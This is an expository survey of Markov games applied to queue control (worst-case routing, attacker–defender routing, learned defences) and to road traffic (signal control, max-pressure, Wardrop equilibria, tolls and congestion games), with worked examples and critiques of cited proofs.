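v(s) = c(s) + γ(1 − λ)v(s) + min [dᵢ + γλv(s + eᵢ)] + Σ max [θᵢ(aᵢ) − γaᵢ(v(s) − v(s − eᵢ))].

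The minimum is over the router's two choices, the sum is over the two servers, and each maximum is over that server's possible rates. If queue i is empty, its bracket contains only θᵢ(aᵢ).

No term combines the two players' actions, so each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does. Both players therefore have stationary, pure optimal policies, and seeing the opponent's choice first wouldn't help. Game theorists call these AR-AT games, for additive rewards and additive transitions. The single-queue admission game isn't one, because a packet can arrive and leave within the same step, so the cost of admitting it depends on the current speed of service.

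The routing game still covers a version of admission control, because sending a packet to queue 2 amounts to rejecting it if all of that queue's costs are zero.

### Switching curves

Let Dᵢ(s) = v(s + eᵢ) − v(s) be the cost of one more packet in queue i. Altman's argument relies on two inequalities, for i and j different:

Dᵢ(s + eᵢ) ≥ Dᵢ(s + eⱼ) ≥ Dᵢ(s).

The right-hand inequality, called supermodularity, means that a longer queue j never lowers the cost of adding a packet to queue i. The left-hand inequality means that adding a packet to queue i costs at least as much when the previous packet joined queue i as when it joined queue j. Together they give Dᵢ(s + eᵢ) ≥ Dᵢ(s), which is convexity in the length of each queue.

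The router compares v(s + e₁) with v(s + e₂), after allowing for the charges. When queue 1 grows by one packet, the difference v(s + e₁) − v(s + e₂) changes by D₁(s + e₁) − D₁(s + e₂), which is nonnegative by the left-hand inequality. Queue 1 therefore becomes less attractive as it grows and, by the same argument, more attractive as queue 2 grows. On a grid of queue lengths, the states where the router picks queue 1 are separated from those where it picks queue 2 by a rising line called a switching curve, the two-queue version of a threshold.

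Server i maximises θᵢ(a) − γaDᵢ(s − eᵢ). Since Dᵢ rises with both queue lengths, the worst-case service rate falls as either queue gets longer. If θᵢ is convex, the expression is convex in a, so its maximum lies at an end of the interval and service is always at its highest or lowest rate. Control theorists call this a bang-bang policy. Altman calls service "nondecreasing" in the queue lengths in one sentence of the infinite-horizon theorem and nonincreasing in the next. "Nondecreasing" appears to be a misprint, because the proof takes limits of finite-horizon policies in which service falls as the queues grow.

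Altman uses value iteration to argue that v satisfies both inequalities whenever c is nondecreasing and satisfies them too. However, the proof of the left-hand inequality has a gap, because it checks server i's contribution but not server j's, which can make the inequality fail.

Suppose each packet in queue 2 beyond the first costs 1 per step, and each packet in the whole system beyond the third costs another 2. These costs satisfy Altman's conditions. Let γ = ½ and λ = 0.2. Server 1 has a fixed rate of 0.2, and server 2 can have any rate from 0.1 to 0.5, for a charge of 0.75 times the rate. With two steps to go, state (1, 2) costs 1.25 more than state (2, 1), and state (2, 2) costs 1.45 more than state (3, 1). If d₁ is 0.135 higher than d₂, then with three steps to go the router should pick queue 2 in state (1, 1) but queue 1 in state (2, 1), even though queue 1 has grown. A longer queue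 1 raises the cost of waiting throughout the system, so the adversary slows server 2, which makes queue 2 the worse choice.

Altman's conditions therefore do not guarantee a switching curve. The missing case causes no problem when the service rates are fixed. With variable rates, a designer can compute v and check the inequalities directly, because the step from the inequalities to the policies is valid.

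### Queues without a limit

The contraction argument needs weighted distances, as in the single-queue game with an unlimited buffer. Altman gives each state the weight κ^(s₁+s₂) for some κ between 1 and 1/γ, and requires the holding cost to be at most a constant times this weight. At most one packet arrives per step, so the weight grows by a factor of at most κ. With discounting, this factor becomes at most γκ, which is below 1. If γ = 0.9, for example, κ must be below about 1.11. Any polynomial holding cost meets the condition, because the weight grows exponentially with the total number of packets.

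For average costs, Altman instead requires λ to be below the lowest possible rate of each server, so that each queue can handle all the traffic alone, even under the worst service. If each server's slowest rate is 3 packets per second, arrivals must stay below 3 per second, although the two servers together can handle 6.

Altman and Hordijk's survey, *Zero-sum Markov games and worst-case optimal control of queueing systems*, uses general conditions of this kind to extend several results about the form of optimal policies from discounted to average costs.

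### Joining the shortest queue

Altman and Nahum Shimkin studied a router with any number of queues and equal service rates, in which an adversary also distributes some extra service capacity without the router's knowledge. They proved that the simple rule of sending each packet to the shortest queue is optimal in the worst case. Their proof shows that the value, which the router tries to minimize, is Schur-convex. Here that means moving a packet from a shorter queue to a longer one never lowers the value. Sending a packet to a longer queue has the same result as sending it to the shortest queue and then moving it to the longer one, so it can't do better.

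In *Stochastic Scheduling Games with Markov Decision Arrival Processes*, Altman and Koole (1993) let the adversary control the arrivals instead. The servers have fixed but possibly different speeds. The arrival process has its own state, and the adversary's actions determine how that state changes and how likely a packet is to arrive. Since these actions may depend on the queue lengths, the adversary can represent an upstream router whose objective is unknown.

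The router then has an optimal policy that never sends a packet to a queue that is both longer and slower than another queue with room. If all servers are equally fast, the router sends each packet to the shortest queue with room. If the faster server has the longer queue, the rule doesn't determine which queue to use.

Altman and Koole also delay the router's information. If the router must choose a queue before it sees the new state of the arrival process, but knows the adversary's latest action, neither player has to randomise. If it doesn't know that action either, both may have to randomise. The rule about longer and slower queues holds in every version. If the servers are equally fast, neither player has to randomise even in the last version.

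A related problem has one server and several classes of customer. The µc-rule multiplies each class's waiting cost per unit of time, c, by its service rate, µ, and serves the class with the highest product. A class with a waiting cost of 3 and a service rate of 2 has a product of 6, so it goes ahead of a class with a cost of 5 and a rate of 1. Altman and Koole prove that the rule is optimal against worst-case arrivals if a class with a higher product never has a lower service rate, as in this example. When the arrival process cooperates with the server, the known result requires the opposite order of service rates. With several servers, their worst-case proof requires all classes to have the same service rate.

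### Controllers with different aims

The other controllers in a network usually have costs of their own and aren't trying to do harm. In Altman's *Non zero-sum stochastic games in admission, service and routing control* (1996), one controller decides whether to allow arrivals and another runs the server. Whenever the queue empties, the server stops for a period called a vacation, and its controller decides how long that lasts. Both controllers' costs rise with the number of customers, but their cost functions may differ.

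This game has a stationary equilibrium in which both controllers use threshold policies, and each randomises in at most one state. The proof doesn't need convex costs, unlike the proof of the worst-case admission result. The same paper finds an equilibrium between a router and a controller who assigns extra service capacity to one of several queues, in which the router joins the shortest queue. But unlike a worst-case optimum, an equilibrium guarantees the router nothing if the other controller departs from it.

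Individual users can also route themselves. In another game by Altman and Shimkin, summarised by Altman and Koole, each arriving user chooses between a personal computer and a central one that divides its capacity equally among its users. Later arrivals can slow the central computer further, so a user has to consider them before joining. Every equilibrium policy has a threshold, with users joining the central computer when few others are using it.

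Suppose the central computer completes one job per minute on average, job sizes are exponentially distributed, and a personal computer takes four minutes. If nobody else joins, a user who brings the number of jobs to n is equally likely to finish in any position, so the expected time is (n + 1)/2 minutes. With eight jobs this is 4.5 minutes, and later arrivals can only make it longer, so nobody should join as the eighth user. The equilibrium threshold may be lower, depending on how many people are expected to join later.

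### Games with budgets

A network user may have a limit on spending as well as a cost to minimise. Altman, Sarkar and Solan (2007) study a zero-sum game between a customer and a service provider in *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*. Only the provider's actions affect the transitions. The provider's constraint limits an expected discounted cost, so it depends on how often play visits each state. The customer's subscription constraint limits a cost based on the planned probability of each action in each state, even if play never reaches that state, just as a subscriber pays for access whether or not they use it.

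Constraints like these link the states, so the players can no longer solve one stage game at a time. But if the provider's constraint depends only on the provider's own actions, a single linear program finds the value and an optimal stationary policy for the customer, and its dual gives an optimal stationary policy for the provider. If the constraint also depends on the customer's actions, the program contains products of unknowns and is not linear.

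Defining the game is also a problem when one player's actions can make the other break a constraint. The customer might try to cause a violation or might be indifferent to one. Altman and colleagues assume indifference, because other versions of the game may have no pair of optimal policies.

### Routing under attack

Some routers face real opponents, whereas the slow server in a worst-case model is only a way of planning for uncertainty. In *Cost-aware Defense for Parallel Server Systems against Reliability and Security Failures*, Xie, Wang and Jin (2023) consider a system of identical servers in which each arriving job normally joins the shortest queue. An attacker can misdirect a job to the longest queue, for instance by falsifying the queue lengths. The operator can prevent this by defending the routing decision, for example with encryption or data checks. Attacking costs A per unit of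 time and defending costs B. The running cost is the number of jobs in the system plus the defence cost minus the attack cost. The attacker maximises the discounted total of this cost over time, and the operator minimises it.

Let δ be the expected future cost of sending the next job to the longest queue instead of the shortest, weighted by the chance of an arrival. Leaving out terms that neither player can influence, the stage game is

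| | Operator: don't defend | Operator: defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: don't attack** | 0 | B |
| **Attacker: attack** | δ − A | B − A |

An attack does damage only if the operator doesn't defend, so this game isn't additive and randomising returns. There are three cases:

- If δ is at most A, the attacker does nothing and the operator doesn't defend.
- If δ is above A but at most B, the attacker attacks and the operator puts up with it, because defending would cost more than the damage.
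- If δ is above both, the attacker attacks with probability B/δ and the operator defends with probability 1 − A/δ.

In one example, two servers are busy half the time on average, with A = 0.1 and B = 0.2. At δ = 0.5, the attacker attacks 40% of the time and the operator defends 80% of the time, so 8% of jobs go to the wrong queue. At δ = 2, the attacker attacks 10% of the time and the operator defends 95% of the time, so only 0.5% of jobs go to the wrong queue. The operator defends more often when attacks are more damaging, so attacks become rarer.

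Xie and colleagues prove by value iteration that δ never falls when the longest queue grows or the shortest shrinks. The borders between the three cases are therefore thresholds, and the operator defends more often when the queues are less balanced.

They also give a condition under which the queues stay stable. In every state with unequal queues, the share of misdirected jobs must be below

(µ · total number of jobs − λ · shortest length)/(λ · (longest length − shortest length)),

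where λ is now the arrival rate and µ is the service rate of each server. With µ = 1, λ = 1.6 and queues of 10 and 0, this is 62.5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If total capacity exceeds demand, an operator who always defends satisfies it, but a policy that minimises discounted cost may not.

The operator's optimal policy depends on the attacker's cost A, which the operator is unlikely to know. Suppose the operator assumes A = 0.1 and defends 80% of the time at δ = 0.5, but A is actually 0.05. Each attack then gains the attacker 0.2 · 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, so the attacker always attacks, and 20% of jobs go to the wrong queue instead of 8%.

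When faults are random, the operator is the only player, and its best policy is a deterministic threshold rule. Faults can overwhelm an unprotected system. Suppose two servers have a combined load of 80%, a fault affects 90% of arrivals, and 90% of the affected jobs go to the same server. That server receives at least 0.9 · 0.9 · 1.6 ≈ 1.3 times the work it can handle, so its queue grows without limit.

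### Learning to defend

In a follow-up, *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks*, Zhan and Jin (2025) adapt minimax-Q to servers with different speeds. An unlimited queue has too many states for a table, so they approximate each Q-value by a weighted sum of five quantities per server: a constant, the queue length after routing, its square, and indicators for attack and defence. With three servers, the algorithm learns only 15 weights.

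Zhan and Jin simulated systems with three and six servers, where attacking cost 8 and defending cost 6 per unit of time. They could not compute the exact equilibrium, so they used a neural network as the benchmark.

| | Three servers | Six servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost above benchmark, with squared lengths** | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| **Cost above benchmark, without squared lengths** | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| **Agreement with benchmark policy, with squared lengths** | 97.5% | 97.3% |

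The new method converged after about 5,000 iterations and the network after about 240,000, though the paper's introduction gives 10,000 and two million. The percentages don't measure the distance from the true equilibrium, because the network's error is unknown.

Zhan and Jin also present a proof that the weights converge with probability one, but one step doesn't follow. The proof requires the force pulling the weights back towards equilibrium to be strong enough, but shows only that it isn't too strong. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

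In *Learning for Robust Routing Based on Stochastic Game in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Wang, Kwasinski and colleagues (2016) study radio devices that forward packets on channels that licensed users have left idle. Some relays are malicious and try to delay the traffic. The honest devices learn routes by a form of fictitious play and estimate from experience which neighbours to trust. In simulations, this reduced the harm from the attacks.

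None of these studies reports a trial in a working network. Joining the shortest queue is popular in practice, but the rule is intuitive, so its popularity is weak evidence of game theory's influence. Games are also a small part of research on controlling queues. *An Overview for Markov Decision Processes in Queues and Networks* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) cites more than 340 works but lists only six in its paragraph on stochastic games, three of them by Altman alone or with Hordijk.

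## How are Markov games used to control road traffic?

Cars queue at junctions much as packets queue at routers, but unlike packets, drivers choose their own routes. Road traffic therefore leads to two kinds of Markov game. In signal control the players are the traffic lights, and in route choice they are the drivers.

### Two signals in a row

Suppose a main road passes through signal A and then signal B, and a side street crosses it at each signal. At every step, both signals choose which of their two roads gets a green light, which lets up to c cars through. Let x and y be the main-road queues at A and B. Let g be 1 if A gives the main road a green light and 0 if the side street gets it, and define h in the same way for B. The queues then change to

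x′ = x − g · min(c, x) + new arrivals

y′ = y − h · min(c, y) + g · min(c, x).

The last term counts the cars that A has just released, so A's green light produces B's arrivals. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a store-and-forward model, in which cars join the next queue as soon as they leave the previous one. If some cars turn off between the signals, only the remaining share enters the equation for y.

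The state of the game is the list of all four queues. Each signal's payoff for a step is minus the number of cars waiting at its own approaches, because each of those cars waits for one step.

The two payoffs can conflict. Suppose a green light lets three cars through. Three cars are waiting on the main road at A, two on A's side street and six on the main road at B. B's side street is empty and no more cars arrive, so B keeps the main road green. A clears one of its roads in the first step and the other in the second. The table adds up the cars still waiting after each step.

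| | Waiting at A | Waiting at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A serves the main road first** | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| **A serves the side street first** | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Signal A gets a better payoff by serving the main road first. But the three cars it releases only join the back of the queue at signal B, while two cars that could have left stay on the side street. If each signal's payoff were minus the total number of waiting cars, A would serve the side street first. The signals would then share the same payoff, so the game would be a Markov decision process with a single controller.

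A common payoff makes sense when one city runs all the signals, and separate payoffs make sense when neighbouring towns each run their own. Engineers also use separate payoffs to split a large problem into smaller ones.

### Too many states

Suppose an intersection has four approaches and we distinguish ten queue levels on each. One intersection has 10⁴ states, which value iteration can handle easily. Five intersections have (10⁴)⁵ = 10²⁰ joint states, and a computer that updated a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years for one round of value iteration. If each signal can choose among eight combinations of green lights, each joint state also has 8⁵ = 32,768 joint actions.

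*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) simulates networks of up to 196 intersections, or 10⁷⁸⁴ states by the same count. Solving each intersection separately doesn't avoid the problem, because its arrivals depend on what its neighbours do. Engineers therefore use local rules or learned policies, which lack the guarantees of value iteration.

### Max-pressure control

The best-studied local rule is max-pressure control, in which the signal chooses the phase with the highest pressure. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. For each movement, the signal subtracts the length of the queue the cars would join from the length of the queue they would leave. If the cars would spread over several queues, it subtracts the average length of those queues, weighted by the share of cars going to each. It then multiplies the difference by the number of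 cars a green light can release per step. A phase's pressure is the sum of these results over its movements.

In the example, the main road at A has a pressure of 3 · (3 − 6) = −9 and the side street has a pressure of 3 · (2 − 0) = 6. The rule therefore serves the side street first, which is also best for the network.

Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides devised the rule for radio networks in 1992, and two groups adapted it to traffic signals about twenty years later. We can see why it works by measuring congestion as the sum of the squared queue lengths. Moving one car from a queue of length x to one of length y changes this sum by 2(y − x + 1), so the phase with the highest pressure is roughly the one that reduces congestion fastest.

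Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that the rule keeps average queues finite whenever some mix of phases could serve every movement faster than its cars arrive. In Al Asif and colleagues' version of the proof, the expected sum of squares changes by at most k − εX per step, where X measures the size of the current queues and k and ε are positive constants. Since the sum of squares can't be negative, the long-run average of X is at most k/ε. The theorem therefore rules out queues that grow forever, but k/ε may be large, so it doesn't guarantee short waits. It also doesn't show that the rule is an equilibrium.

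The proof also assumes that queues take up no space, but on a real street a long queue can reach back to the previous junction and block it. Al Asif and colleagues describe several versions of the rule that allow for this, for example by dividing each queue's length by the number of cars its road can hold. Unlike radio links, traffic signals also lose time whenever they switch phases and must give pedestrians a turn.

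### Learned policies in simulation

A learned policy is usually a neural network that picks a phase based on what the signal can detect nearby. Zhang and colleagues trained one on street layouts and traffic counts from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, and compared it with max-pressure control and with fixed timing, which repeats the same schedule regardless of traffic. The table shows average travel times in seconds over a simulated hour.

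| Network | Cars | Fixed timing | Max-pressure | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jinan, 12 intersections** | 4,365 | 290 | 245 | 198 |
| | 5,494 | 317 | 246 | 191 |
| | 6,295 | 346 | 274 | 199 |
| **Hangzhou, 16 intersections** | 2,983 | 432 | 289 | 248 |
| | 6,984 | 359 | 349 | 251 |
| **New York, 196 intersections** | 10,676 | 1,507 | 1,180 | 748 |
| | 15,862 | 1,660 | 1,536 | 1,039 |

Travel times under the learned policy were 30% to 50% shorter than under fixed timing and 14% to 37% shorter than under max-pressure control. Max-pressure control did little better than fixed timing in the busier Hangzhou test, where arrivals varied between 39 and 230 cars per minute.

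Zhang and colleagues counted any trip still under way at the end of the hour as ending then. If cars entered at a steady rate and none reached its destination, the average trip would therefore last only about 1,800 seconds. The New York average of 1,660 seconds suggests that many cars were still on the road when the hour ended, so the table probably understates the differences between the methods there. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each level of traffic and tested it at that level, whereas a signal on a street has to cope with all levels.

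*CoordLight* treats the signals as a team and tries to maximize the sum of their discounted payoffs, rather than find an equilibrium. This is difficult because the network is large and each signal observes only part of it.

In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) call their model a "constrained Markov game", but all signals receive the same payoff, which depends on how many cars in the network are moving and how many are waiting. The constraints limit how long a light may stay green and how often the signal may skip a light or a phase. The method penalizes violations and raises the penalty when they become too frequent. In simulations it did 10% to 13% better than three other learning methods, but they did not compare it with fixed timing or max-pressure control.

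This use of the name is common. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes network-wide signal control as a problem for cooperative agents. Satheesh and Powell do cite an earlier signal study that used Nash-Q, which computes an equilibrium of each estimated stage game. But Nash-Q is guaranteed to converge only under narrow conditions, and the conflict between A and B gives no reason to expect that they hold here.

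Other studies give each signal its own payoff. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates seven intersections on North Avenue in Atlanta and sets each signal's payoff to minus the delay on its own approaches. This defines a general-sum game like the one between A and B, although learning from separate payoffs doesn't ensure that the signals reach an equilibrium. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) also uses local payoffs, on a simulated grid of nine intersections, but trains a single policy that all signals share. No signal can then change its policy alone, so the training isn't designed to find an equilibrium.

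Some researchers instead measure delay, which leaves out the time a car would need on an empty road. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the average delay at medium demand was 27 seconds per car with a learned policy and 51 seconds with fixed timing. It was 42 seconds with actuated signals, which respond to passing cars by fixed rules. Actuated control is a useful baseline because it shows how much of the gain comes from reacting to traffic at all, which here is about 9 seconds.

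Zhu and Tan (2026) point out in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* that learned policies don't automatically keep queues finite. They let the learner decide only how to combine several measures of pressure. The max-pressure rule still chooses the phase, so its guarantee of finite queues still holds.

### Trials on streets

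There is much less evidence from real streets, and the trials that Al Asif and colleagues describe tested rules related to max-pressure control rather than learned policies. In one trial, a version of max-pressure control that used travel times instead of queues reduced travel time by 4% compared with fixed timing. This gain is far smaller than those in the simulations, but engineers had already optimised the fixed schedule, which left less room for improvement.

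The other trial covered seven intersections in India and Indonesia. The controller estimated delays from crowdsourced data, so it didn't need road sensors, and gave more green time to approaches with longer delays. Delays generally fell compared with fixed timing. However, the controller didn't account for congestion further along the road, so the trial provides little evidence about the part of max-pressure control that links one signal to the next.

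Neither trial involved solving a Markov game, and the adaptive systems that cities already use don't solve one either. SCATS, for example, chooses among predefined timing plans.

### Drivers as players

Max-pressure control assumes that a fixed share of cars turns each way at every junction. But drivers may change their routes when signals or queues change. To predict this, we have to treat the drivers as players.

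The usual model has so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects congestion. In a Wardrop equilibrium, every route in use takes equally long and no unused route is faster. In ordinary routing games, a driver knows where each turn leads. Daniel Calderone and Shankar Sastry added chance in 2017 with Markov decision process routing games. For example, a ride-hailing driver can choose a district in which to look for passengers but not where the next passenger wants to go. *Variable Demand and Multi-commodity Flow in Markovian Network Equilibrium* (Yu, Calderone and colleagues, 2019) develops these games further.

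Let y(t, s, a) be the number of drivers who are in state s at time t and choose action a. Each of them has a cost φ(y), which rises with y and can be a different function for each t, s and a. The driver then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on what other drivers do. Because there are so many drivers, everyone's policies determine almost exactly how many are in each state, so each driver faces a Markov decision process with known costs.

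To find an equilibrium, we solve one optimisation problem:

minimise Σ ∫₀^y(t,s,a) φ(u) du

subject to Σ y(t + 1, s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) · y(t, s′, a′) for every t and s.

The sum in the objective runs over all t, s and a. In the constraint, the left-hand sum runs over a and the right-hand sum over s′ and a′. The starting numbers in each state are fixed, and no y may be negative.

The objective, which is not the drivers' total cost, is useful because its derivative with respect to y(t, s, a) is φ(y), the cost of that choice to a driver. If a few drivers switch from one plan to another, the objective changes by the number who switch times the difference in expected cost between the two plans. At the minimum no such switch can lower the objective, so no driver can reduce their expected cost by changing plans. Conversely, every equilibrium is a minimum because the problem is convex. The objective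 is convex because the costs rise with y, and the constraints are linear because the transition probabilities are fixed.

*Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) traces the version without chance to work by Martin Beckmann and colleagues in 1956. The objective is a potential, here for a whole population of drivers. If the costs are strictly increasing, the equilibrium numbers are also unique, as *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (2019) notes. *Congestion-aware path coordination game with Markov decision process dynamics* (2022) extends the approach to games with finitely many players and a suitable convex potential.

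A computer can solve the problem by repeating a few steps. It holds the costs at their current levels, finds the lowest-cost plan by backward induction, calculates how many drivers would be in each state if everyone followed that plan, and moves the current number in each state part of the way towards that figure. Yu and colleagues develop methods of this kind and also let drivers stay at home or finish at different times. The calculation handles each driver's state separately, so it avoids the joint states that make signal control hard.

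### How far from the best travel times?

An equilibrium can be inefficient because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) points this out for both Nash and Wardrop equilibria. Suppose drivers can choose between a long road that always takes 60 minutes and a short one that takes 60x minutes when a share x of them use it. The short road never takes longer, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and the trip takes 60 minutes. If half the drivers used each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

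The ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible when every cost has the form φ(y) = py + q, with p and q at least 0. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this for ordinary routing games in 2002, and a short argument covers the games with chance too. Let y be the equilibrium numbers and z any other numbers that satisfy the constraints. At the equilibrium costs no plan is cheaper than the ones in use, so Σ φ(y)y ≤ Σ φ(y)z. For each term on the right,

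φ(y)z = φ(z)z + p(y − z)z ≤ φ(z)z + py²/4 ≤ φ(z)z + φ(y)y/4.

Adding these up shows that the total cost in equilibrium is at most the total cost under z plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the best attainable total.

If delays rise more steeply, the gap can be larger. A standard formula for road delay uses the fourth power of traffic. If the short road takes 60x⁴ minutes, the equilibrium is still 60 minutes, but sending about 67% of drivers down the short road gives an average of about 28 minutes. The ratio of these times is 2.15, the largest possible when costs are polynomials of degree at most four with no negative coefficients. The ratio has no upper limit as the power increases.

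Tolls can close the gap. If each driver also pays a toll of yφ′(y), the delay that one more driver causes the others, the derivative of the objective becomes φ(y) + yφ′(y). This is the derivative of yφ(y), so the equilibrium now minimises total travel time. In the first example the toll is worth 60x minutes, so drivers are indifferent between the roads when 120x = 60, with half of them on each. *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction* instead uses tolls to make the equilibrium meet limits that a planner sets.

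### When congestion affects what happens next

The convex problem assumes that transition probabilities don't depend on the other drivers, which is often false. A ride-hailing driver is less likely to find a passenger in a district full of other drivers, and a road may stay jammed for some time after too many cars have used it.

In *Markov Population Potential Game*, Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) let both the payoffs and the transitions depend on what the whole population does, and give conditions under which a potential still exists. The condition on payoffs often holds in transport, but the one on transitions generally doesn't. When only the payoff condition holds, a solution of the optimisation problem is an approximate equilibrium in a limited sense, meaning that in each state the actions drivers use have expected totals within ε of one another. This guarantee doesn't cover unused actions,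 so a driver might still gain more than ε by trying one. Liu and colleagues also give bounds on ε and an algorithm that converged more steadily than the usual averaging method in experiments on an artificial game.

A Markov congestion game has finitely many players, and each road has a state. At each step, every player chooses up to q roads. The cost of road e and its next state both depend on its current state sₑ and the number nₑ of players using it. The model suits repeated commuting better than a single journey, because the state doesn't record where each driver is.

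If the state never changed, the game would have an exact potential, which Robert Rosenthal found in 1973:

Φ = Σ [cₑ(sₑ, 1) + cₑ(sₑ, 2) + … + cₑ(sₑ, nₑ)],

where the sum runs over the roads. When a driver moves from one road to another, Φ loses the last term for the old road and gains a new last term for the new one. These are the driver's old and new costs. Over many steps the match is only approximate, because the driver's choice also changes the future states of the roads and therefore the costs of others.

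In September 2026, Etesami bounded the mismatch for n players by

α = 4nqγδ/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the most that one extra user can change the probabilities of a road's next state. The bound doesn't grow with the number of states. Etesami expects δ to be small when there are many players, so that independent learners can get close to an equilibrium.

This seems too optimistic for roads. The bound contains n times δ, and nδ is at least as large as the change in a road's next state when its load goes from zero to all n players. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, α is informative only if it is below 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, with one road per driver, nδ must therefore be below about 0.028. Going from no drivers on a road to all of them could then raise the probability that it is jammed at the next step by less than three percentage points. The true mismatch may be smaller than the bound, but the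 theorem gives no useful guarantee for roads where jams persist.

Etesami's results are theorems, applied to job scheduling instead of road traffic. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies learners that don't need a potential, but the aim is coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria.
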